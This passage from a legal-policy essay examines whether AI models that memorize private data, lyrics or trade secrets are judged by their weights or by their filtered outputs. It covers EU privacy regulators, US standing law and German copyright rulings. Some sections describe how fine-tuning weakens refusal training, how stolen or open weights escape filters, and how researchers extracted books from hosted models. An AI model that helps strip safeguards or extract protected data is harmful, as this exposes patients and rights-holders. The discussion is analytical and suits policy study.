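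A filter can also screen for specific names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever certain names came up. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the claim after he threatened to sue. The block did not affect OpenAI's API, the service software developers use to access its models.

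A name filter would protect the patient more thoroughly than exact matching, since it would also block paraphrases. But it would block everything else about her too, and everything about anyone who shares her name. For a time, ChatGPT refused to process the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI later called a mistake by one of its tools. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

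### When the model moves

The company's safeguards last only as long as it controls the model. The table shows what happens to each one when somebody modifies the model, reuses it or takes it away.

| Safeguard | A customer fine-tunes the model on the company's servers | The company puts the model in a new product | An outsider has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | May weaken | Remains | Remains until the outsider trains it away |
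| System instructions | Remain if the company still adds them | Need adding again | Absent |
| Blocking during generation | Remains | Needs adding again | Absent |
| Filter on finished replies | Remains | Needs adding again | Absent |

A company that hosts its model has a chance to repair a leak. Ahmed and colleagues told the providers in September 2025 that they had extracted books from four hosted models, and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models from its chat interface. In December the method still worked on some of the systems, so repair is neither automatic nor quick. A company that has published its model's weights can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

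A provider doesn't always fully control the model it hosts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' own paid services. Customers of these services never receive the weights, but they can still change how the model behaves. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to rely more on its output filters and test them on modified models as well as the original.

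A hosted model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who steals them gets everything they encode without the company's filters, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread across the internet, although the company had offered them only to approved researchers.

A developer can also copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's replies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A filter that reliably blocks the lyric should also keep it out of the replies used for training, but it wouldn't stop someone who steals the weights from getting the lyric.

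### Judging a model by what it holds

People who want to judge the model by its contents can point out that safeguards fail, customers switch them off, and the weights may end up with someone who never had any safeguards. If the diagnosis is in the weights, the patient depends on every future holder of those weights to keep it private.

When a model stops stating something about a person, she also can't check whether the data is still in it. The privacy group noyb has raised this problem in complaints against OpenAI. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people, and it stopped repeating the story. noyb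 objects that the false data may still be in the system and that Holmen has no way to find out. An earlier complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI argued it could block on certain prompts but could not correct.

The model may have made up the murder story on the spot, so the story isn't a clear example of a fact held in the weights. noyb concedes that the damage may be smaller if nobody shares the false information. But its complaint about checking applies wherever the story came from, because Holmen can see only what the service returns. A blocked reply looks the same whether or not the model has stored a claim about him.

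The usual answer is that society already lets institutions hold information that could do harm if it leaked. The patient's hospital also has her records, and hackers could break into it, but people accept this as long as the hospital guards the records properly. American courts took a similar approach to the full scans behind Google Books. Liu and colleagues recount that authors argued hackers might release the scans, and that the courts called Google's security "impressive" and the authors' fears "hypothetical".

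This is a good answer to the claim that any possession is too risky, but the hospital has a need for the diagnosis and control over it that the AI company lacks. The hospital needs the diagnosis to treat the patient, and it can look up her record, show it to her, correct it and eventually delete it. The AI company has no use for her diagnosis, may not know that the model contains it, and can't reliably find it in the weights. A good output filter does little to make up for these problems.

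### Judging a model by what it does

The rival view is that the law should treat a model that reliably withholds a fact as it treats people who lawfully know things they must not say. A doctor remembers her patients' illnesses and has a duty not to disclose them. An engineer who leaves the coating manufacturer still remembers 214 °C. No court would order either of them to forget, but the law regulates what they say and how they use what they know.

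The comparison between a silent model and a discreet doctor has limits. The doctor learned the diagnosis because the patient came to her for help, whereas the model's developer collected a leaked letter. The doctor can consider who is asking and why, and she can lose her license if she talks. Unlike her memory, a model can be copied onto a thousand computers and then trained to stop withholding what it knows. Lemley and Cooper also warn against reading too much into the word "memorization", which brings to mind a student preparing for an exam.

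Defenders of this view can keep the principle without comparing models to brains, because a doctor's duty of secrecy covers her filing cabinet as well as her memory, even though a filing cabinet is easy to copy. It is harder for them to avoid the question of how the developer got the information. The principle protects people and organizations that obtained a secret properly, but it does much less for a developer that should never have had it.

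A more developed version of the argument comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as a matter of appropriate flows of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The patient may tell her neurologist her diagnosis in confidence, but it would be wrong for the neurologist to pass the same information to her employer. The theory explains why privacy isn't only about secrecy, and it seems to suggest that a diagnosis that never leaves the model's weights does no harm.

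Applied to the example, though, the theory is less favorable to the company. The letter went from the hospital to whoever leaked it, then to a website, then into the training data. Each of those flows broke the terms on which the patient gave her information, and filtering the model's output doesn't undo that. It is less clear whether training on the letter was another improper flow, since the company could have trained the model without anyone there reading it. The theory doesn't settle whether the information has reached no new recipient or has reached everyone who will ever be able to question the model, with the filter only delaying its delivery.

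The most practical argument against a possession test, which would judge a model unsafe merely for containing harmful information, is that any capable model would fail it. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a chemist or a doctor includes many things that could hurt someone. Ippolito and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between memorized personal information and common knowledge is blurred.

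That argument works well for general knowledge and badly for the three items in the example. A model can explain epilepsy without information about who has it, discuss the song without being able to recite it, and describe how coatings cure without one manufacturer's exact setting. A possession test could be limited to specific items like these, but it would be hard to apply in practice, because the company would have to find one letter in an enormous collection before training, or find its traces in the weights afterwards.

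Those who would judge a model by its behavior also lack good evidence of how often models disclose protected material in ordinary use. Lemley and Cooper describe the frequency of unintended regurgitation as poorly understood and seldom studied. A company that has measured its disclosure rate can make a serious case that its silent model is safe. An absence of complaints is not enough to make that case, since the people affected may never learn what the model disclosed to someone else.

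### Who controls the weights

How to judge a silent model depends on who has the weights. If one company keeps them on its own servers, it is reasonable to judge the service by its behavior. The company can log attempts to get the lyric, improve the filter and take the model offline. Its case is stronger if it applies the same safeguards in every product, limits fine-tuning, protects the files against theft and lets an independent auditor test the model behind the filter, so that the patient doesn't have to rely on the company's own claims.

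For an open-weight model, the two tests are nearly the same, because what the model "does" includes whatever any downloader can make it do. A filter on the developer's own website makes no difference. The tests still differ somewhat because some memorized passages are too improbable to come out in any realistic number of tries, and it would be odd to call a model dangerous because of them. But if a modest amount of prompting or fine-tuning brings an item out, the developer has in effect given it to everyone who downloads the model.

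Many arrangements lie between these two. The company might license the model to a bank that runs it on its own machines, or sell the business to a buyer with different standards. It might publish an old model once a better one is available. A hosted model can therefore be judged safe only under its current operator, and its safety has to be reassessed whenever someone else obtains the weights.

Even a filter that stops 99.9% of requests lets some through, and the acceptable failure rate also depends on the item. Each failure produces one more unlicensed copy of the songwriter's lyric, which is already all over the web, and money can probably compensate for it. A single answer may harm the patient if it goes to her employer. The manufacturer loses its advantage as soon as one competitor learns the temperature, and blocking every later request won't restore it.

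## Privacy law: when a model counts as personal data

In Europe, the patient may have a case against the company even though no user has seen her diagnosis and the company's filter may keep it hidden. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, and Article 4(2) lists storage as one kind of processing, alongside collection, use and disclosure. A clinic that locks her file in a cabinet and never opens it is still processing her data. It needs a legal basis for keeping the file, and she can ask for a copy. If the model's weights legally count as containing her diagnosis, the company has similar duties for as long as it keeps the weights. Otherwise, the GDPR covers only the training and the model's later outputs.

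European human rights law also requires a justification for storing data about someone's private life. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), British police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people they had arrested. S., arrested at eleven for attempted robbery, was acquitted, and prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper. The European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to respect for private life, whatever anyone later does with the data. This was true even though a DNA profile is in code that only a few people with the right computer technology can interpret.

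A state can justify such an interference if it is proportionate. The United Kingdom lost because it kept material from unconvicted people indiscriminately and, for the most part, indefinitely. The patient couldn't sue the company in this court, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not businesses. The judgment also doesn't settle what a model contains. The British government accepted that a DNA profile is personal data in the hands of anyone who can identify the person, but regulators have disagreed about whether the same is true of a model's weights.

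### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server does not count as processing personal data. This is the most developer-friendly position available.

HmbBfDI's argument starts with how a model splits text into tokens. The name of an invented person, Mia Müller, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments contains information about anyone. The weights record how the fragments relate to one another. In some contexts, for instance, "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. HmbBfDI considers this a pattern in the language, not information about Ms Müller. It also rejects the comparison with encryption, because no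 key can turn a model back into its training data the way a key completely restores an encrypted file.

HmbBfDI then turns to the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what the GDPR means. The Court's cases on personal data have covered items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. HmbBfDI reads these cases as requiring personal data to have a targeted link to a person, which it says a token lacks.

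Researchers have, however, extracted personal information from models. HmbBfDI points out that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence. It also relies on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment about IP addresses, under which a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, cost and labor. HmbBfDI thinks extraction probably fails this test because it takes expertise, the attacker needs the training data to confirm the result, and breaking through technical protections may be a crime in Germany.

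If HmbBfDI is right, the patient has rights over what people type into the hosted service and what it returns, but none over the model. The filtered service returns nothing about her, so she has nothing to correct or erase. More strangely, if the company published the weights and thousands of people downloaded them, none of them would be processing her data until someone extracted the diagnosis. HmbBfDI does tell organizations to guard against extraction, which is sensible advice but seems inconsistent with the claim that the model contains no personal data.

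The token argument would also imply that a text file of the hospital letter contains no personal data. The file is a series of numbers, each standing for a character, and no single number reveals anything about the patient, but their arrangement does. Weights can preserve the arrangement of a very long text, as the Harry Potter extraction showed, and a diagnosis takes only a few words. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that larger models memorize more personal data. It also notes that researchers have managed to alter specific facts inside models, although HmbBfDI had written that nobody could adjust the learned parameters individually without putting the whole model at risk.

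The argument that extraction takes too much effort is weak for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can easily test a sentence. A researcher needs the training data to confirm an extraction, but an employer who asks about a job applicant may believe the answer without checking it.

HmbBfDI has a stronger argument about most of the people in the training data. A person mentioned once on a single web page may leave no recoverable trace in the model, and a model that has learned that Müller is a common surname holds no information about any particular Müller. The Danish authority made a similar point in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions. But this is a reason to examine each model rather than exempt all of them.

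### The two likelihoods in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to settle the matter. The EDPB published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. National authorities, including Hamburg's, are supposed to take the utmost account of the opinion when they investigate a model, though the Court of Justice could still disagree.

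The EDPB refused to exempt models as a class. It wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original but still carries the original information. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about DNA profiles.

Some models fail automatically, because their developers built them to provide personal data from the training set. The EDPB's examples are a model that imitates a particular person's voice and a model that answers questions about specific people with information from its training data. For any other model trained on personal data, the authority has to look at two likelihoods:

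- The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. The EDPB expressly includes probabilistic extraction. In the patient's case, that would cover the comparison of her name with invented ones.
- The likelihood that someone obtains such data from the model's answers, whether or not they were trying to. A customer might ask about the patient's health, or might ask for a short biography and get the diagnosis unprompted.

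The model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average across everyone is not enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on text about 100 million people, and an attacker could extract something about one in a million of them. That is still 100 people, and if the patient is one of them, the model isn't anonymous.

The opinion doesn't quantify "insignificant". It cites the same paragraph of *Breyer* that HmbBfDI used, where the Court treated the risk as insignificant if identification is illegal or takes so much effort that it is practically impossible. The two authorities therefore apply the same legal test and disagree largely about the technical facts. The evidence since then has mostly supported the EDPB's view. Two of the commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested output book text in response to a plain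 request.

It's also unclear whether the likelihood is per question or over the life of the model. A regulator that looked only at the rate per question would treat two people alike even if one was asked about far more often. If the service reveals the patient's diagnosis once in every 100,000 conversations about her, and fifty people ask about her in a year, the chance that any of them learns it is about 0.05%. At the same rate, a celebrity who is the subject of a million questions a year would have the fact disclosed about ten times.

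Short facts are also difficult because a model can guess them. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. At one point it asks for evidence that no output relates to anyone whose data was used in training. Taken literally, this requirement would cover even pure guesses about the patient, and perhaps no general-purpose chatbot could meet it. A more workable reading would count the answer only if it depends on her data, which an auditor could check with the invented names.

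### Whose efforts count

Both likelihoods depend on what people might do to the model. Recital 26 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that accompanies its binding articles, refers to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the company. The EDPB lists objective factors for judging which means are reasonably likely: the training data and the model itself, how the company releases the model, any further information an attacker would need, the cost and time needed to get it, and the technology available now and in the foreseeable future.

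Several of these factors count against the company. The letter is a unique record, which makes the patient easier to identify. The people most likely to want the diagnosis, such as an employer or a former partner, already know the patient's name and need little else. Extraction techniques also keep improving, so a model that passes the test this year may fail it later.

The company's filter helps only with the second likelihood, that of someone getting personal data through queries. The EDPB says output measures might make this harder without affecting direct extraction by someone with access to the model. It asks authorities to consider direct access in every case, including unintended disclosure of the model, which would cover theft of the weights. An authority can accept less testing for an internal model that only employees can use than for a public one. The hosted model in the example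 falls between these cases, because the public can query it but only the company has the weights.

*Breyer* makes it hard for the company to rely on the argument that its own engineers have no reason to look up the patient. The German government ran the website in that case and couldn't identify visitors from their IP addresses alone. The addresses could still be personal data in its hands if it had a legal way to get the names through the authorities, for example after a cyberattack. The government needed only a realistic route to the names, not any particular interest in one visitor. If an engineer could read the diagnosis out of the weights in an afternoon, the hosted model is probably not anonymous for the company, however good the filter is.

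An open-weight model has to withstand anything a downloader is reasonably likely to try, including further training and probes. The developer can't recall the model if a new technique extracts the diagnosis two years later.

### What the developer has to document

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a controller must be able to show that it complies. The patient, who cannot inspect the weights, therefore doesn't have to prove that her diagnosis is in them before an authority can act. According to the EDPB, if an authority can't confirm from the company's documents that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the company has breached this principle.

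The opinion sets out what the file should ideally contain:

- the data protection impact assessment, or the company's reasons for not doing one, and any advice from its data protection officer
- the measures taken for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses
- the analysis of how well the model should resist attack in theory, including the ratio of training data to parameters
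- reports of the tests, showing who ran them, when and how, and what they found
- whatever the company told its customers about the remaining risks

Authorities should also ask whether the developer excluded unsuitable sources, filtered out irrelevant personal data before training, and used a technique such as differential privacy. The presence or absence of any one of these items is not conclusive. The EDPB adds that successful tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks they covered.

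The company in the example would have trouble with this file. The entry for the website that hosted the leaked letter would show that the company either hadn't checked the site or had checked it and used it anyway. A thousand failed attempts to extract song lyrics would give the authority almost no information about medical records.

### How CNIL would test the model

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, turns the opinion into something closer to a procedure. Any developer who trains a model on personal data must carry out an analysis, which starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorized some of that data. These signs include training data with names, exact birth dates, rare records or duplicates, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and published attacks on similar models. One sign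 can be enough to require attack tests, but finding no signs doesn't prove that the model is safe.

One of CNIL's examples is a language model trained on huge collections of free web text that the developer used without modification. CNIL concludes that this model needs testing, and so would the model of the company in the example. The risk to the patient herself is less clear. Her letter is rare, which CNIL treats as a risk because models tend to memorize unusual records. But it appears only once, which lowers the risk, since duplication is another of the main risk factors.

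CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and working up to difficult ones. As soon as one succeeds, the developer can either stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is just as easy to extract, or continue testing to find out which types are harder to extract. CNIL describes a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports, in which codes or other substitutes replace the patients' names. Simple questions extract some of the public text. If the hospital stops there, it has to treat the medical reports as equally exposed, but further testing may show that they are better protected, and the hospital can then choose its safeguards accordingly.

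For a hosted service, the most important part of CNIL's guidance covers systems built on a non-anonymous model, whose weights may contain personal data. CNIL accepts that in some cases use of such a system falls outside the GDPR, if the company's protections make the likelihood of extracting personal data through the service insignificant. Even a malicious user must have no realistic way to reach or copy the model, and the provider must always run attack tests on the complete system. The provider can limit access, alter outputs and log usage, but contract terms that forbid extraction can only supplement technical protection. CNIL also recommends that the provider give customers enough documentation to check its claim that the GDPR does not apply.

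Suppression can change the legal position of a hosted service's customers without changing the status of the model. A bank that uses the well-protected service to summarize contracts might not be processing the patient's diagnosis at all, but the company that owns the weights would be, and would still need a legal basis for keeping them.

An open-weight model can't benefit in the same way, because the developer hands over the weights that the protections are meant to shield. A business could download the weights and build a protected system of its own. But CNIL says the provider's obligations apply when it shares a non-anonymous model, even with a recipient who intends to build such a system.

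If a provider concludes in good faith that its model is anonymous and later turns out to be wrong, it must consider whether it has suffered a data breach. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours. It isn't necessarily at fault if it documented a thorough analysis and an unforeseeable technical advance invalidated its conclusion. To improve the tools for such analyses, CNIL's *PANAME* project, an 18-month partnership with other French public bodies and researchers, aims to produce a software library that standardizes privacy tests for models.

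### Personal data for one holder and not for another

CNIL's approach implies that the weights can be personal data for the company even when a customer who uses the service processes none. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* offers some support for this view of data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

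The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the decision, reports the Court's finding that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. The Court also found that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But the duty of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view, not from that of Deloitte, which received the data. The Court decided the case under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

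The second finding helps the company less than it may seem to, because Deloitte had comments without names, whereas the hospital letter names the patient. A model that has learned the letter has probably linked the diagnosis to her name, so anyone who types in her name supplies the information needed to identify her. The Swiss law firm VISCHER makes this point in *Language models with and without personal data*, which describes the prompt as the means of identification. For each application, the firm asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. Nobody types patients' names into a tool that summarizes shipping contracts, but a recruiter might type a candidate's name into a tool for background checks. The same hosted model could then process the patient's health data in the second product but not in the first.

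This approach gives the publisher of an open-weight model little reassurance, because nobody can predict what its downloaders will type. The legal position would be different if the letter had identified the patient only by a hospital number. The hospital could still tell who she was, but most downloaders couldn't, unless they could work it out from her age, her village and the date of her seizure.

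The finding on the duty to inform supports the opposite conclusion. When the company collected the letter, it had the patient's name and diagnosis in plain text. The GDPR therefore applied to that collection and to the training, even if the finished model turns out to be anonymous. Whether the weights are personal data is a separate question from what an authority can do about unlawful training.

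### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, would have stated in the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organization without means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if somebody else could identify them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement, it would go beyond the Court's case law and significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

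The member states agreed with the regulators. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, wants to keep the existing definition and add standards on pseudonymization. The European Parliament had yet to agree on a position. There, members had proposed the more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking that noyb's *Ranking* analyzed. The final negotiations can't start until the Parliament agrees on a position, and the existing definition applies for now.

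Another part of the package matters more to the patient. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies. Opinion 28/2024 did not examine this rule but noted how broadly the Court of Justice had read it in a 2023 case against Meta. Under that reading, if an organization collects data in bulk and can't separate the items at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. On a strict interpretation, one hospital letter could make an entire web scrape unlawful.

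The Commission therefore proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI development and operation despite efforts to keep it out. The draft, as the dentists' association CED (2026) reproduces it, requires the controller to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If the controller still finds some in its datasets "or in the AI system or AI model", it must remove it. This wording implies that a model can contain personal data, which HmbBfDI denied.

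According to the Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a controller may find it disproportionately difficult to remove memorized data, notably if it would have to re-engineer the model. In that case, it should instead effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs, being disclosed, or otherwise becoming available to third parties. This would give suppression a formal place in privacy law, as a second-best duty for a controller that can't reasonably remove the data it has found.

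A company that hosts its model might meet such a duty with a strong filter and good security. It is hard to see how a company with an open-weight model could, since publishing the weights makes everything in them available to third parties. The company in the example would also have to show that it had tried to keep health records out of the training data, which it could not do if it had scraped everything indiscriminately.

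The exception may well change before it becomes law. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed its aim but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the model's life. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council has added its own safeguards.

### The United States: injury and disclosure

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so an American patient would have to rely on a specific statute or a traditional claim such as public disclosure of private facts. To sue in federal court, she would also need standing, which requires a concrete injury. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) makes such an injury very difficult to show if the diagnosis has never left the model.

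TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a product that flagged people whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing such an alert, and Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The parties had no evidence that it had sent out any reports on the other 6,332.

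The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 6,332 people had no standing to claim damages over the inaccurate files. Justice Kavanaugh compared the files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that a file might be sent out later could support a request for an injunction if the harm was imminent and substantial, but it could not by itself support damages. Justice Thomas, dissenting, wrote that courts had long allowed people to sue over the violation of a duty owed to them personally, without any further injury.

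The filtered hosted model is very like the drawer. The patient could argue that her case is different because her diagnosis is accurate and private, while the TransUnion files were false. A court would then compare her harm to disclosure of private facts instead of defamation, but that wrong also requires disclosure. She might do better with intrusion upon seclusion, which covers prying and doesn't require publication. But she would have to persuade a court that a program pries into her affairs when it automatically collects a web page, and the person who leaked the letter is a more natural defendant for that claim.

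*TransUnion* may not help the patient even with an open-weight model, which thousands of people may have copied. The plaintiffs in that case also argued that TransUnion had published the alerts to the vendors who printed its mailings. The Court answered in a footnote that publication generally requires evidence that someone read the document and did not merely process it. Someone who downloads a file of several billion numbers hasn't read the patient's diagnosis. The patient would need to show that somebody had asked the model about her and received the answer, or that there was a substantial and imminent risk that somebody would. The Court left open whether emotional distress might count as an injury for people who know about the false file, so a patient who learns that her diagnosis is in a public model may have another argument.

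Standing limits who can sue in federal court, but it doesn't change what the law requires. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and a state regulator can enforce a privacy statute without showing that anyone was injured.

### California's definition

The text of California's privacy law goes further than the EDPB. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in many formats, including paper documents, video files and "abstract digital formats". This last group includes compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". HmbBfDI had rejected the comparison between a model and an encrypted file only months before the bill became law.

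The statute sets no minimum likelihood for "capable". An open-weight model that produces the diagnosis after determined prompting seems to qualify. The hosted service is harder to classify, because the law refers to AI systems, not models, and its wording doesn't settle whether a filtered system counts as capable. The company could argue that the system includes the filter and so is incapable of revealing the diagnosis. The patient could reply that the company can turn the filter off at any time, just as the owner of an encrypted file can decrypt it.

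Other parts of the act narrow its effect. It applies only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, and it excludes information lawfully available to the public. A leaked hospital letter shouldn't fall under that exclusion, though much of what a model holds about public figures will. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. For other violations, the patient depends on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

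### Removing names from health data

The main federal rules on medical privacy, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), bind hospitals, most other healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that handle records for them. They normally don't bind an AI company that picks up a leaked letter from a website. The patient could complain to the federal health department about the hospital's handling of the letter, but HIPAA gives her no right to sue.

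A hospital that wants to share records for training can take them outside HIPAA by de-identifying them in one of two ways. It can remove eighteen types of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, provided it doesn't actually know that what remains could identify someone. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small". This standard resembles the EDPB's "insignificant", but the expert assesses the dataset before the hospital shares it, while the EDPB's test applies to the trained model and takes account of people who were never supposed to have the model.

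*Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) concerned several years of anonymized patient records that the University of Chicago had given Google for software to predict patients' medical needs. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued that Google knew enough about people to work out whose records they were. A federal appeals court dismissed the case for lack of standing because he hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had identified him or anyone else.

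The letter in the example went online with the patient's name in it, so de-identification would have protected her only if it had happened before the leak. De-identification is more relevant to a hospital that trains a model on its own records. An American hospital that has properly removed the eighteen identifiers can treat its notes as outside HIPAA. CNIL's French hospital also disguised its patients' identities before fine-tuning, but CNIL still classed the reports as sensitive personal data and called for attack tests on the model. A note that describes a rare form of epilepsy in a retired lighthouse keeper will identify him to people who know him, even without his name.

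## Copyright in Europe and the United Kingdom: whether model weights are a copy

Copyright includes the reproduction right, the exclusive right to make copies, so the songwriter doesn't have to show that anyone has read the lyric. Someone who photocopies a novel and locks the pages in a drawer has still made a copy. The company's liability for the weights themselves therefore depends first on whether they contain a copy of the lyric.

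In November 2025, the Munich and English courts reached opposite results on whether model weights are a copy, based on very different evidence. The Court of Justice of the EU now has its first generative AI case before it, which may not settle the question.

### A broad right and an exception for mining

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, known as the InfoSoc Directive, covers direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form ...". Something can be a copy even if people need a device to read or hear it, as with an MP3 file of a song.

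In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an extract of only eleven words could be a reproduction in part if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. A Danish media monitoring firm had scanned newspaper articles and kept each search word with the five words on either side. The Court set a limit in *Pelham* (2019), a case about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. It held that a musician who alters a sample until listeners can't recognize it does not reproduce the recording. By the same logic, a lyric that a model outputs with a few wrong words is probably still a reproduction, while a new song in a similar style is not.

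The reproduction right is broad enough to cover ordinary training, since a developer must copy texts to collect them and feed them to the model. European developers therefore rely on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Anyone, including a business, may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose without paying, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rightholders can opt out, including by machine-readable means for works online.

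Legislators wrote the EU's text and data mining exception before chatbots were a commercial product. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a continuing debate about whether it applies to generative models. The United Kingdom never adopted it, and its own exception covers only non-commercial research.

### GEMA v OpenAI: nine songs

GEMA, the German collecting society, licenses music on behalf of songwriters and composers. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. As evidence, GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. The questions named the song but did not include its text, so the objection that the user had typed in the work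 did not apply.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users produce the outputs with their prompts and should be held responsible for those outputs.

The Munich Regional Court I compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found them too long and complex to match by chance. It therefore attributed the match to memorization and found that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a form from which they could be reproduced.

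The court considered it irrelevant that OpenAI's weights are probabilities and not readable text. Article 2 covers copies in any form, and it is enough that people can perceive the work with technical aids, in this case the chatbot. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* summarizes the theory that a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request.

The court accepted that developing a language model can fall within the mining exception, which covers the copies needed to assemble the training data, such as those made when a developer converts a file or loads it into memory. These copies serve only to analyze the work, so they don't interfere with the author's ability to exploit it. Memorizing a lyric does, because the model can then supply the lyric itself. The court concluded that memorization goes beyond extracting information and is not mining. It refused to extend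 the exception by analogy because that would leave authors unprotected against a risk that arises entirely on the developer's side.

The court also rejected OpenAI's defenses that the lyrics were an insignificant accessory to its training data and that the songwriters had implicitly consented by letting their lyrics appear online. Training was not a use the songwriters had to expect. The court found that ChatGPT's answers separately infringed copyright, and it held OpenAI responsible because the users' simple prompts had not determined the content.

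Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) objects to reports that the judgment closes the mining exception to AI developers. It says the court confirmed that the exception permits training as long as the training doesn't lead to memorization. That reading fits the judgment, but it means a company can lawfully copy a lyric into its training data and then infringe copyright when the weights come to encode it, at a point in training that nobody can observe. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates beforehand, and they can test the model afterwards, but they can't know in advance which texts it will memorize.

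The same chamber went further in 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited four acts involving six compositions, including reproducing them in Germany through memorization in the model and communicating them to the public by offering the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 files, which count as copies even though they discard some of the original. The mining exception couldn't have helped Suno much anyway, because the court found that the company had gotten around YouTube's download restrictions to scrape the songs.

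The Suno ruling shows that the chamber's theory is not limited to text, but it came from the same court, so it is weaker support than a second court's agreement would be. OpenAI appealed the 2025 judgment, and higher courts could still reject the theory.

### Getty Images v Stability AI: an article that is not a copy

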